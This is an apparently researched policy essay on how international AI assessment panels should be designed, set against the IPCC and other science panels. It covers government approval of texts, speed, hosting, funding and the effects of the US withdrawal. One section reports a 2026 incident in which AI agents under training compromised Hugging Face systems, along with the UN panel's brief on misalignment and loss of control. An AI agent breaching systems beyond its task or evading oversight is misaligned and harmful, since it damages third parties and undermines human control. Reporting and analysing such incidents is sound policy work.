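Even without governments, scientists would face some pressure to understate their findings. *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". It reviewed studies that compared earlier projections, including the IPCC's, with what happened later, and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes and had overestimated others less often. The paper suggested that norms such as restraint and moderation were partly responsible, because scientists who sound alarmed risk losing their colleagues' respect.

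Comparing a draft with the approved text can show what governments changed, but not whether the draft was accurate. If scientists had already understated a risk by half, delegates could approve every word and the summary would still mislead. Critics who assume the draft was accurate will blame governments for some of the caution that came from scientists.

AI experts may not share climate scientists' bias, or they may have several biases of their own. Some have staked their reputations on warning about catastrophe, and others on dismissing those warnings. A panel that includes both groups could settle on cautious wording, even if neither group is cautious by temperament, because each can block wording it opposes.

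### What carries over to AI

An AI panel would give governments more findings that are easy to dispute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to review methods for estimating risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant by listing the ways its parts can fail. This is harder for AI systems, because people use them for many purposes and nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. Researchers have described catastrophic scenarios in some detail but have few methods for estimating how likely they are, and experts dispute both the scenarios and the estimates.

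Suppose a draft gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid within five years. A delegate who wants to replace "10 to 40 per cent" with "possible" can correctly say that the estimate rests on judgement. IPCC authors can sometimes point to 30 climate models, but an AI panel's authors would have to defend their own judgement.

Better measurements would solve only part of the problem. The Berlin delegates deleted emissions data that were much more certain than any forecast, because the data singled out groups of countries. The closest equivalent in AI is a comparison of national capabilities, such as the UN AI panel's estimate of the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power. If governments had to approve such figures by consensus, either country could insist on replacing them with a global total.

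States that host the leading AI firms would have another advantage, because their officials may have seen confidential test results that the authors have not. A delegate from one of these states could call a finding out of date without showing the newer evidence, and the authors could not easily tell whether the objection was honest. Under the IPCC's rules, they could reply that the summary must match the full report, but that reply is weaker when AI evidence is known to go out of date quickly.

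The potential benefits of approval are also smaller for now. An agreed text is most useful where governments regularly negotiate commitments and cite its sentences to each other, as they do in the UN climate talks. AI has no such negotiations. Delegates might therefore be more relaxed about wording, since less depends on it, but then their approval would also give the report less authority. An AI panel that adopted line-by-line approval today would accept most of the drawbacks in the hope of a benefit later. Consultation on drafts, with published replies, looks like a better starting point.

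A panel could instead relax the approval rule. Under the two-thirds majority rule that Morse and colleagues proposed, neither the United States nor China could have removed the investment chart alone. But the rule would not have protected the emissions data in Berlin if enough developing countries had together opposed including them.

### Panels without approval can hide disagreement too

Scientists who control the text can still play down their disagreements to produce something everyone will sign, as critics say the UN AI panel did in its Preliminary Report. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened, because a panel without government delegates has no public dispute for journalists to report. The Berlin deletions became known partly because the authors were angry with the governments and complained publicly.

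Averages can hide disagreement as well. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of some accident at 10 per cent and the other half at 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, or "about as likely as not" in the IPCC's standard vocabulary, which no member of the panel believes. A government might then prepare for a moderate risk, unaware that the experts have two incompatible theories of how the technology works.

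Panels have several ways to show such differences, and each gives readers different information.

| Method | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote | Which sentence somebody disputes | Often too short to explain why |
| Note in the record of the meeting | Which government objected, and to what | Few readers of the report will see it |
| Minority statement | The dissenters' reasoning | One person's view can look as weighty as 15 people's |
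| Confidence terms | How strong the evidence is and how far experts agree | Does not describe the competing views |
| Anonymous survey of members | How many members hold each view | Does not give their reasons |

A finding can survive a government's objection if the objection is put on record. The investment chart that delegates removed in 2022 came up again at the 2023 session, this time for the full synthesis report. After recording in the session's report that it opposed the country categories, the United States accepted an edited version of the chart. The chart appears in the longer report but was not restored to the summary.

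Even the threat of a footnote recording a country's dissent affects negotiations. Delegates regard such a footnote as a serious embarrassment because it shows that consensus has failed, and most do not want the document to name their country. During the dispute over 1.5°C, China was eventually the only country still objecting. Delegates considered recording its disagreement, argued about whether to name it, and settled on caveats. A panel that routinely named dissenters might get fewer frivolous objections, but also fewer honest ones from small states that depend on a powerful neighbour.

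Confidence terms work best when scientists disagree about the amount of evidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence and the level of agreement separately, and may then give an overall confidence level. They can also use likelihood terms with numerical meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. But the Kyoto passage shows that a confidence label can't make an uninformative sentence useful.

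For disputed AI forecasts, a panel could combine an anonymous survey with short minority statements. It might report that 22 members put the chance of a particular accident below 20 per cent, 12 put it above 60 per cent and six gave no estimate, then give each side a paragraph to explain its reasoning. This would take more space than a single probability, but officials would learn what evidence might change the experts' minds, and members would have less need to obscure their differences with a vague word like "could".

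### A test that would separate wording from authority

Researchers have not tested the two predictions against each other. The studies of IPCC summaries show how the wording changed, but not what officials understood from each version or whether approval made them trust the summary more. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) notes that surprisingly little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the summaries' main messages.

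Researchers could randomly give officials either the authors' draft or the approved text of the altered passages, without saying which, and ask factual questions about the findings. Officials who read the Kyoto draft, for example, should be able to explain why the treaty had limited effects. If readers of the approved passages generally did worse, that would be evidence of dilution, but if they did better, approval would have made the text clearer. Independent scientists could check both versions against the full report, in case the clearer one was less accurate.

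To test whether government approval gives a report authority, researchers would need passages that governments approved without changing. All the officials in the study would read the same passages, but only half would be told that governments had approved them. Any difference between the two groups in trust, or in willingness to cite the passages in a ministerial briefing, would then come from the approval rather than the wording. Officials from countries that had opposed a finding would be the most informative group.

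Researchers can recruit policymakers for experiments. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes an experiment in which policymakers gave their own estimates of future warming, then saw the projections of 30 climate models in one of three graphical formats. The same approach would work with diplomats who handle AI.

An AI panel could test whether approval makes governments more likely to stand by a text later, which an experiment on readers could not show. It could divide its first summary into pairs of similarly sensitive sections. Governments would comment on every section but approve only one in each pair, chosen by lot. Over the next few years, researchers could count how often officials disputed findings from each group. They would have to count as losses any findings that governments had deleted, since otherwise approval would look successful just because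 it had removed everything controversial. If governments disputed the remaining findings as often as those that only scientists had approved, approval would not have made them more likely to stand by the text.

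## Can one panel be both fast and widely accepted, or are several needed?

Most steps that make governments more likely to accept a report also make it slower. Approving the text line by line, recruiting authors from more countries and answering outside reviewers all take time. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single organisation could produce an AI assessment that was quick, rigorous, broad and backed by governments.

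Some argue that one panel can't easily be both fast and widely accepted. In their view, a report confined to advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, while a broader one would take longer and give governments more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed research would exclude the newest results, and leaving the work to scientists would weaken political support.

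Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports from different organisations. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved. Independent academics would write the other at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little say after that. This second report would continue the work of the Safety Report, with more countries taking part, a permanent host and long-term funding. If only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

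One objection to creating two bodies is that a single organisation can publish at several speeds. IPBES has a fast track, and the 2025 Oxford proposal combined an annual report with quicker papers from working groups. That proposal shares an author with the Carnegie paper, which favoured two bodies, so a supporter of two bodies could also see merit in one.

Pouget and colleagues feared that a shared organisation would make the independent report slower, less focused and less independent. Suppose a panel publishes a quick paper on cyberattacks that annoys a government just before that government has to approve the panel's main report. The government could hold up the main report until the panel softened the paper. It would have less leverage if another organisation had published the paper.

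### Three possible hosts

Pouget and colleagues used four criteria to score three possible hosts for the independent report: the OECD, the International Science Council and the network that national AI safety institutes were then forming. A competent host has the money, contacts, expertise and experience for the job. An independent one can work with many governments and companies without any of them capturing it. A robust one can keep going through political and commercial disputes. A globally inclusive one attracts a wide range of countries, including at least those that lead in AI.

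| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The small number of countries behind the safety institutes helped the institutes' score on one criterion and hurt it on another. Only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up institutes, and they were on friendly terms, so a serious quarrel was unlikely. But most of them were rich, the group was smaller than the one that had backed the Safety Report at Bletchley, and it was unclear whether China would join. The institutes were also new and varied widely, although the British and American ones had hired leading specialists.

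The OECD was the safest choice on competence. It already publishes technical reports every year, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and has long experience of AI policy. However, its 38 member states generally decide by consensus, and China is not one of them. The International Science Council had the widest reach and the most independence from governments. But it had only recently expanded its work on AI, and it would need outside money for such a large project, so a dispute with a funder could put the report at risk.

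Pouget and colleagues called the scores initial indications and did not pick a winner. The choice depends partly on which weaknesses a host could fix. With enough money, the International Science Council could hire AI specialists within a year or two, whereas the OECD would struggle to bring China in as an equal partner. That makes the council a better candidate than its "uncertain" score for competence suggests, though it might still lack the influence to get companies' data.

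### Linking two reports without merging them

The UN could use the independent report's technical detail, which would give that report more political weight. Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum of understanding in which the UN would publicly request the independent report each year and explain how it would use the findings. The two organisations could also hold joint events, share some experts and staff, and give each other membership or observer status.

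They also wanted the independent scientists to be able to publish without waiting for a UN process and without pressure to bring their findings into line with the UN's. They thought the UN should not rely on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, because governments that felt excluded from that report might then reject the UN's as well.

These rules would allow the reports to contradict each other. If one called a risk likely and the other called it remote, governments could quote whichever suited them. The two groups of scientists could reduce this problem by publishing a short joint note explaining why they disagreed, without changing either report.

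### How long each panel takes

The timetables of existing panels support part of the argument for two reports. According to Pouget and colleagues, an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Oweke gives six to seven years for an IPCC cycle and three years for an IPBES assessment. The Safety Report and the UN AI panel have both been much quicker.

| Report | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, full cycle | Varies | Five to seven years |
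| IPBES assessment | Varies | About three years |
| Safety Report, interim edition | November 2023 to May 2024 | Six months |
| Safety Report, first full edition | November 2023 to January 2025 | 14 months |
| Safety Report, two Key Updates | October and November 2025 | Nine and ten months after the first edition |
| Safety Report, second edition | February 2025 to February 2026 | 12 months, including planning |
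| UN AI panel, Preliminary Report | 3 March to 1 July 2026 | Four months from the first meeting |
| UN AI panel, first thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | About two months after the incident it assessed |
| UN AI panel, first full report | Due in time for May 2027 | About ten months after the Preliminary Report |

After its first two publications, the International AI Safety Report issued a First Key Update in October 2025 and a Second Key Update in November, so that governments did not have to wait for the next edition. That edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

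AI could advance considerably while a slow panel prepares its assessment. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By a rough calculation, if that pace continued, AI could complete tasks between 35 and 500 times longer after the three years of an IPBES assessment, compared with about four to ten times longer after the 13 months between the Safety Report's two editions.

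In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues reported a change near the lower end of that range. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer agents can complete tasks that take a person much longer.

The long schedules of the IPCC and IPBES leave time for repeated review by experts and governments, but the evidence is older by the time their reports are published. The Safety Report leaves out government approval but keeps most of the other review steps. Its second edition lists 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and dozens of individual researchers as reviewers. The team completed that edition within a year, including about five months of planning. An annual report can therefore have serious outside review, provided that nobody has to approve it line by line.

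The UN panel's Preliminary Report left out much more, including wider consultation with outside experts. This consultation would have been especially useful for the chapter on the economy, because the panel has only one economist.

The panel had little choice but to skip outside review, because the first Global Dialogue was in July. Even an eight-week review would have taken nearly half the time between the panel's first meeting and publication. beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks* reports that the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That gives the panel ten months, enough for one proper round of outside review, so it has less excuse for skipping it next time.

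### The September 2026 brief

Even an annual report is too slow for some events. The UN panel can also publish thematic briefs. In July it suggested topics such as the environment, child safety and financial markets, but it chose a more urgent one for its first brief. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was training and testing the agents at the time. The panel published its assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, roughly seven to twelve weeks after the incident ended.

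This was very quick for an international panel, but by then both companies had disclosed information and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had investigated independently. The panel used these accounts along with wider research. It could add context for governments, since no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

The panel worked quickly but did not estimate how likely a severe loss of human control was or when it might happen. It also made no formal recommendations and instead described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

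The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", a label UN bodies use for documents that have not been through final editing. Readers can infer little from it about how carefully scientists checked the content. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel linked the timing to the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders gather in New York. The panel promised to post updated versions and list the earlier ones, which is a good way to correct a hurried document. The press release itself shows some signs of haste, as it prints most of one sentence from a panel member twice.

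It is hard to tell how much review the brief received. Oweke had written in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The press release mentions no outside reviewers.

The brief quickly got attention. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered it the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), which largely repeated the press release. This is weak evidence that China accepts the panel's authority, because the incident involved two American companies. A brief about a Chinese developer would be a better test. Bengio also attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after publication, although he might have attended anyway.

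The brief made no recommendations, but some readers thought it did. The UN's own news service ran a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel was partly responsible, because its press release quoted a member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". In a slower process, someone might have noticed that the quote didn't match the brief.

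The most detailed criticism came two weeks later, from three of the Umeå researchers who had criticised the Preliminary Report. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had chosen this incident and treated it mainly as a problem with AI agents. They blamed more familiar causes: poor security, weak oversight and companies with little incentive to be careful. They thought the panel should have put more emphasis on making companies legally liable and less on technical solutions.

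The difference matters for policy because a government that blames the company might strengthen its liability laws, while one that blames how developers train agents might fund research on training methods. The critics have a point about emphasis, but the panel did not ignore the company's part. In its press release, the panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" before describing the agents' behaviour as a graver concern. The brief also discussed liability, including how hard it is to prove what caused the harm and to cover losses too large for one firm.

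Tucker and colleagues also objected to language that made the agents sound human, such as a comparison with "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology. The panel had explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" referred only to observable behaviour, but the critics thought it did not keep to this. Researchers disagree about the critics' own claim that AI systems categorically lack intentions. A lawyer and a security engineer might have raised most of these points if they had reviewed the draft, and even with two weeks for that review, the brief would have come out much sooner than any annual report.

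Critics of the brief also complained about the panel's general lack of transparency. This gives some support to Pouget and colleagues' worry about running everything in one organisation, because a dispute over a quick paper can damage trust in the body's slower work. Publishing quick papers through a separate organisation would limit the damage, but only if readers could tell the two organisations apart.

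### What became of the 2024 advice

UN member states did almost the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had advised. They created a panel that reports every year and whose scientists control the text. The Safety Report continued, and none of the three candidate hosts took it over. Governments therefore have two independent reports on AI but no slower report that they help write.

The panel produced a broad report in four months, which counts against the claim that a UN body covering many subjects must be slow. This does not show that one body can do everything, because rigour and political support are still most in doubt.

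The panel may yet give governments a larger role. In its Preliminary Report, it promised to take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments would have more reason to read the results if they requested a few topics each year. But if all 193 governments each added a topic, the panel would have to refuse most of them or miss its deadlines.

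### Useful overlap or duplication?

The UN panel and the Safety Report already have several of the links that Pouget and colleagues suggested. Besides Bengio, UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir worked on the 2026 Safety Report as senior advisers, and the UN has a nominee on that report's Expert Advisory Panel. The UN panel's Preliminary Report cites the 2026 Safety Report and uses its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on weak evidence or risk acting too late.

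The United Nations regards its panel as complementary to other efforts, and contrasts its continuing assessments with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The Safety Report does not fit that description well, as it has had two full editions and several shorter publications. A better argument for calling the UN panel complementary is that it has a mandate from the General Assembly and covers subjects the Safety Report leaves out, such as farming, education and child safety.

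Bengio and his co-authors tried to reduce the overlap by narrowing the 2026 Safety Report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel. The report and the panel still cover many of the same topics, including AI capabilities, cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control. The UN panel then chose loss of control for its first brief, although the Safety Report already had a section on it and the Key Updates had shown that the report's team could publish between editions.

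There was still a case for the UN panel to write the brief, because it could put its findings before every government during High-Level Week. Having two bodies also means that if one loses its funding or political support, the other can continue, so governments will not have to start again with new staff and procedures.

Duplication makes more work for both writers and readers. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the two bodies published five documents: two Key Updates, a full Safety Report, the Preliminary Report and the brief. A large government can assign a team to compare them, but a ministry with one AI specialist may read only the summaries. The same experts may also have to contribute to both reports, which leaves them less time for research.

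The shared leadership makes coordination easier, but it weakens one of the best reasons for having two reports, that each can correct the other's mistakes. At a summit session in February 2026, Bengio named AI agents that work for long periods with little human oversight as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Seven months later, the UN panel devoted its first brief to agents. The incident suggests that Bengio was right to worry, and the panel has 39 other members who could have objected to the topic. But if Bengio were wrong about another risk, both reports might be slow to correct the mistake. Choosing a different chair for one of them would make this less likely.

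Bengio and his colleagues do not appear to have announced a third edition of the Safety Report. At the February session, Bengio promised continued support for this kind of reporting but, in Digital Watch's account, gave no date. If the team kept to its previous schedule, the next edition would appear in early 2027, a few months before the UN panel's first full report. The UN panel could then cite the Safety Report's technical findings, explain any disagreements, and use the time saved for outside review and the subjects that only it covers.

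## Where the panel is based, who pays for it and what happens when a state leaves

The UK government could decline to fund a third edition of the Safety Report, and the UN AI panel relies on UN employees and a few donors. A host can affect whom a panel hears from, what it knows and when it publishes, even if the host never edits the panel's reports.

### Influence without editing

In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names 21 people in its secretariat. Nine of them, including Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Three from United Nations University help with drafting and editing. The other nine are rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union.

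Rapporteurs normally record a group's discussions, and the next draft will probably start from their notes. If a working group compared national AI laws with UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics, a rapporteur from UNESCO might write up the recommendation more fully. There is no evidence that this has happened, and members can correct the notes, but people with two or three meetings a week on top of their jobs may not check them closely.

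Hosts also arrange the meetings. The IPCC (2025) budgets CHF 4,000 for each journey, so bringing the UN panel's 40 members together once would cost CHF 160,000 at that rate. Online meetings are much cheaper, but not everyone can join them. Before the IPCC met online in December 2026, more than 30 African governments warned its secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

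A host can also start charging for its help. The World Meteorological Organization, which houses the IPCC's secretariat, used to charge nothing for its administrative support. From 2026 the IPCC has to pay CHF 300,000 a year for part of that support, about 8 per cent of the contributions it received in 2025.

Whoever sets a panel's schedule can decide whether its reports are ready in time to inform decisions. IPCC governments have argued for nearly three years about when the next three main reports should appear. Some want them to inform the 2028 global stocktake, in which countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement, while others think that schedule is too tight. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that governments were considering in October. Under all four, only the physical science report would come out before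 the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The report on cutting emissions could come as late as July 2029.

Access to data is harder for outsiders to see. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs most of the Safety Report's secretariat, tests AI models itself. It may know of results it cannot publish, and it can choose whether to point the report's writers towards a problem or leave them to find it in the literature.

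### Who pays for each panel

| Panel | Where the money comes from | Who could cut it |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | The UN's regular budget, which all member states pay into | The General Assembly, or large members that withhold their dues |
| IPCC | Voluntary gifts to a trust fund (CHF 3.8 million in 2025), plus staff and services from governments and UN bodies | Any large donor, or any government that blocks the budget |
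| IPBES | Voluntary gifts to a trust fund | Any large donor |
| Safety Report | Mainly the UK government, with some staff from Mila | The UK government |
| UN AI panel | Existing UN resources, plus gifts from three governments and a foundation | The UN Secretariat or any of the four donors |

The IPCC's accounts list every contributor since 1989 and include a gift of CHF 213 from Cambodia. The UN AI panel's four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) gave money and in-kind help, but the panel does not publish the amounts.

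Naming the donors may technically satisfy the UN General Assembly's rule that contributions be public, but it doesn't show whether Spain, for example, paid for much of the panel's work or just helped with the three-day meeting in Madrid. A one-page table like the IPCC's would make this clear.

The founding resolution also told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". This let governments create the panel without agreeing on a new budget, but the existing resources were not enough. The panel says it could not have carried out its responsibilities without its donors.

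Translation may be one of the first things cut back when money or time is short. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

### The dispute over the UN panel's secretariat

During the negotiations, governments did not want to put the digital office in charge of the secretariat. They were wary of the rivalry between UN bodies, some of which, according to Oweke, lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that deal with the subject. The resolution mentions that group but not the digital office.

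Governments got the mix of agencies they wanted, but the digital office still runs the secretariat. According to the United Nations, Gill and his office coordinate it, and it has members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. All the staff listed under coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications work in the digital office.

There is a practical case for this arrangement, because somebody has to coordinate staff from several organisations, and a committee of rival agencies might have struggled to help the panel publish in four months. The UN also says that the secretariat provides the support the panel asks for and does not direct its science. But the digital office has its own policies to promote, and it raises money for the panel from governments whose support it may want for other projects.

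Tucker and colleagues want the panel's science separated from its secretariat. It already is in part, because the three drafters answer to the panel on content. The panel could go further by choosing its own drafters and keeping the digital office's staff out of discussions about the text. But it would then lose the advice of officials who deal with diplomats every day and can often tell which sentences will confuse them.

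### What the US withdrawal cost the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the IPCC, IPBES and United Nations University (which employs the AI panel's drafters), but not UNSCEAR.

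The United States had already stopped taking part in the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that the IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer attending meetings, nominating authors or paying. In March 2025, US officials missed a plenary for the first time. NASA also ended its contract to run the support unit for the working group on cutting emissions, and abolished the post of NASA chief scientist, which the group's American co-chair had held. The IPCC's 2025 budget allocated CHF 904,508 of earmarked gifts to a support unit in Malaysia for the same group. Some of that money had come from the United States in 2023 and 2024.

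The United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. In 2024 it gave CHF 1.4 million of the 5.3 million that the IPCC recorded. In 2025 it gave nothing, and the total fell to CHF 3.8 million because other donors together gave about the same as the year before.

Other governments had made up for a missing US contribution once before. In 2016 the United States provided 45 per cent of the IPCC's contributions, and in 2017 it gave nothing. The total still rose slightly because Britain, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and others promised more.

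The American withdrawal explains only part of the IPCC's present trouble. The IPCC (2026) spent CHF 3.1 million more than it received in 2025, and a US contribution at the 2024 level would have covered less than half of that. Contributions from the European Union had already dropped from CHF 3.1 million in 2023 to under 40,000 in 2024, a larger fall than the loss of the US money. (The IPCC records some pledges for several years in a single year, so a comparison of two years can exaggerate a change.)

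In March 2026 the IPCC's secretariat calculated that the panel would run out of cash by the end of 2028 if contributions stayed at the 2025 level and spending went ahead as planned. The current round of reports is due to run into 2029. By June, governments had paid only 19 per cent of the 2026 budget, an IPCC official said in a speech published by PINA, a Pacific news service. The secretariat found that the panel could stay solvent by holding every meeting online and translating nothing, but much of the burden would fall on the countries with the worst internet connections.

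The IPCC has lost a larger share of its US funding than of its US scientists. The US government nominated no authors for the new reports, but other organisations nominated US scientists, and 55 authors work at US institutions. That is about one in 12 of the 664 authors counted by the IPCC (2026). Philanthropists and a group of American universities have raised money for their travel. IPBES may find it harder to keep US scientists, because it takes most of its authors from government nominees.

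The effect on data is mixed. The United States failed to report its greenhouse gas emissions to the UN in 2025. Researchers told Carbon Brief that they could still estimate its carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from energy statistics, but that emissions from farming and land use, and of other gases, were much harder to estimate.

The US government has also given up its say over the wording of the summaries. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) reported that European countries and China could play bigger roles in its place.

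The most immediate threat to the IPCC was a dispute over the timetable among the governments that had stayed. It spread to the budget, as some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour particular dates. The IPCC had CHF 14.7 million in the bank at the start of 2026, but without an agreed budget its secretariat could not have spent any of it on meetings or everyday work in 2027.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in the spring that he felt no "existential angst" about money, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. By December he called the situation "existential". Governments then agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again.

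### Would pooled funds help?

The common fund that Tucker and colleagues recommend would stop donors to the UN AI panel from paying only for briefs on subjects they liked. But most of the IPCC's donors already pay into a common fund, and the IPCC still lost more than a quarter of its income when one of them stopped paying.

A panel could limit that danger by capping each donor's share. If no donor may provide more than 20 per cent of the fund and the others give €800,000 between them, the largest donor can give at most €200,000. The panel could probably survive losing that donor with modest cuts. But a panel with few donors would have to turn money away. The UN panel has only four donors, so it could not meet a 20 per cent cap unless it found a fifth or counted the UN's own contribution.

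Savings can also keep a panel running for a time when its income falls short. The IPCC has been able to run a deficit since 2024 because it had built up a large balance, and it now asks governments to pledge money for several years at once. An AI panel could also ask for multi-year pledges and hold enough in reserve to cover its first year's spending.

The UN's regular budget is safer in one respect, because a government that dislikes UNSCEAR cannot stop paying for it without withholding part of its dues to the UN as a whole. It offers less protection against a government willing to do that, especially the United States, the largest contributor. Withheld dues would also hurt the AI panel, because it relies on staff whom other parts of the UN already employ.

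### Which model loses least?

The Safety Report is a small test of how an independent panel copes without a major government, because the United States is not on the report's 2026 advisory panel. The UK Government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists names and jobs but does not explain why the United States is missing. The absence fits the Trump administration's retreat from international bodies and its vote against the UN panel's members. But neither the British nor the US government appears to have given a reason, so it is unclear whether the United States objected to the report or had lost interest.

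The 2026 edition of the Safety Report still came out on schedule. Governments only nominate advisers to the report, so when one is absent, the report loses some comments on its drafts and perhaps some readers among that government's officials. It keeps its authors, and only the host government can hold up its budget.

Losing the UK would be much worse, because it employs most of the secretariat. The risk has fallen slightly since the 2024 interim report, when the UK government provided the secretariat and Mila contributed one named person, compared with five now. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper recommended a permanent home, which would protect the report better.

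The UN AI panel also lost little when the United States opposed it, because the country was not one of its named donors and the two American members serve as individuals. But the United States could still use visas to put pressure on the panel. The panel will present its next report in New York, and the United States controls visas for foreign experts who want to attend. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened to withdraw visa rights from negotiators who supported a plan to cut shipping emissions.

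No state can formally leave an NGO-housed panel that has no member states. President Trump's order also covered the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include both governments and charities. A panel without member states can still lose a large funder, and governments can put pressure on the universities and academies that support it. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), a group of social scientists, is seeking money from universities, foundations, international organisations and philanthropists. IPSP's *Partnership and funding* gives a planned budget that rises from €1.5 million to €2.5 million by 2027. A French scientific foundation hosts its secretariat in Paris, according to IPSP's *Secretariat*.

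If a country leaves a multi-stakeholder panel, the panel might keep its links with that country's companies. For a panel on AI, those links could be worth more than the government's money, although companies that depend on government contracts might leave too.

A governmental panel has the most to lose when a state leaves, because the state takes its delegation, its nominations and usually its money, and the remaining states can still block each other. An independent panel with several funders probably loses least, if the departing state is not its host. The evidence for this ranking is thin, coming mainly from one country's withdrawal from one large panel and from a single edition of the Safety Report. The IPCC also spends millions of francs a year on a worldwide operation, so a smaller governmental panel might replace a lost donor more easily.

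Access to data could matter more than any of this. Climate scientists can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from its energy statistics, but nobody outside an AI company can reconstruct the results of its unpublished safety tests. If the US government told American AI companies to stop sharing test results with international panels, a panel of any design would lose much of its best evidence.

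## Does a panel's design affect what governments do?

A panel with secure funding and good data can still produce reports that no government uses. "Influence" is a vague word for what is missing in that case, so it helps to break it into four steps that outsiders can check:

1. Officials cite the report in speeches, bills or strategy papers.
2. Governments adopt its terms, for instance by writing its risk categories into a law.
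3. It shapes a negotiation, because delegates build a text around one of its findings or stop disputing a fact.
4. A government changes a law or a budget.

Citations are easy to count but are weak evidence of a panel's influence, since a minister can cite a report to support a policy the government chose years earlier. A new law matters much more, but it usually has so many causes that nobody can tell how much a report contributed.

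### Why cause is hard to show

Governments tend to commission reports on subjects they already plan to act on. If a law follows, the report may have caused it, or the same political pressure may have produced both.

Scientists also take up ideas from governments. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* gives examples of influence in both directions. IPCC reports identified carbon dioxide and methane as gases that needed collective targets, and negotiators then set targets for them. But the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C came from the negotiations, and the IPCC assessed it afterwards. Counting every later law that mentions 1.5°C as a success for the IPCC would therefore partly measure governments' influence on the panel.

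There is also no control group, because every government gets the report at the same time. Governments demand more control over a panel when its findings could cost them a lot of money, which is partly why they set up the IPCC in 1988. Panels run by governments will therefore tend to get the hardest subjects, and may look ineffective for that reason alone.

### Climate and ozone

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common scientific basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they agreed in 1992. Hughes treats the convention as a measure of the IPCC's success, and Velasco and colleagues say its later assessments provided the scientific foundation for the 2015 Paris Agreement. Neither Hughes nor Velasco and colleagues consider what governments would have done without the IPCC.

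The IPCC's influence on negotiated texts is fairly clear. IPCC reports are a formal input to the global stocktake, which takes place every five years under the Paris Agreement. At the end of the first stocktake, in December 2023, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. That figure came from an IPCC summary they had approved nine months earlier. Countries also use IPCC methods to calculate the emissions they report to the UN.

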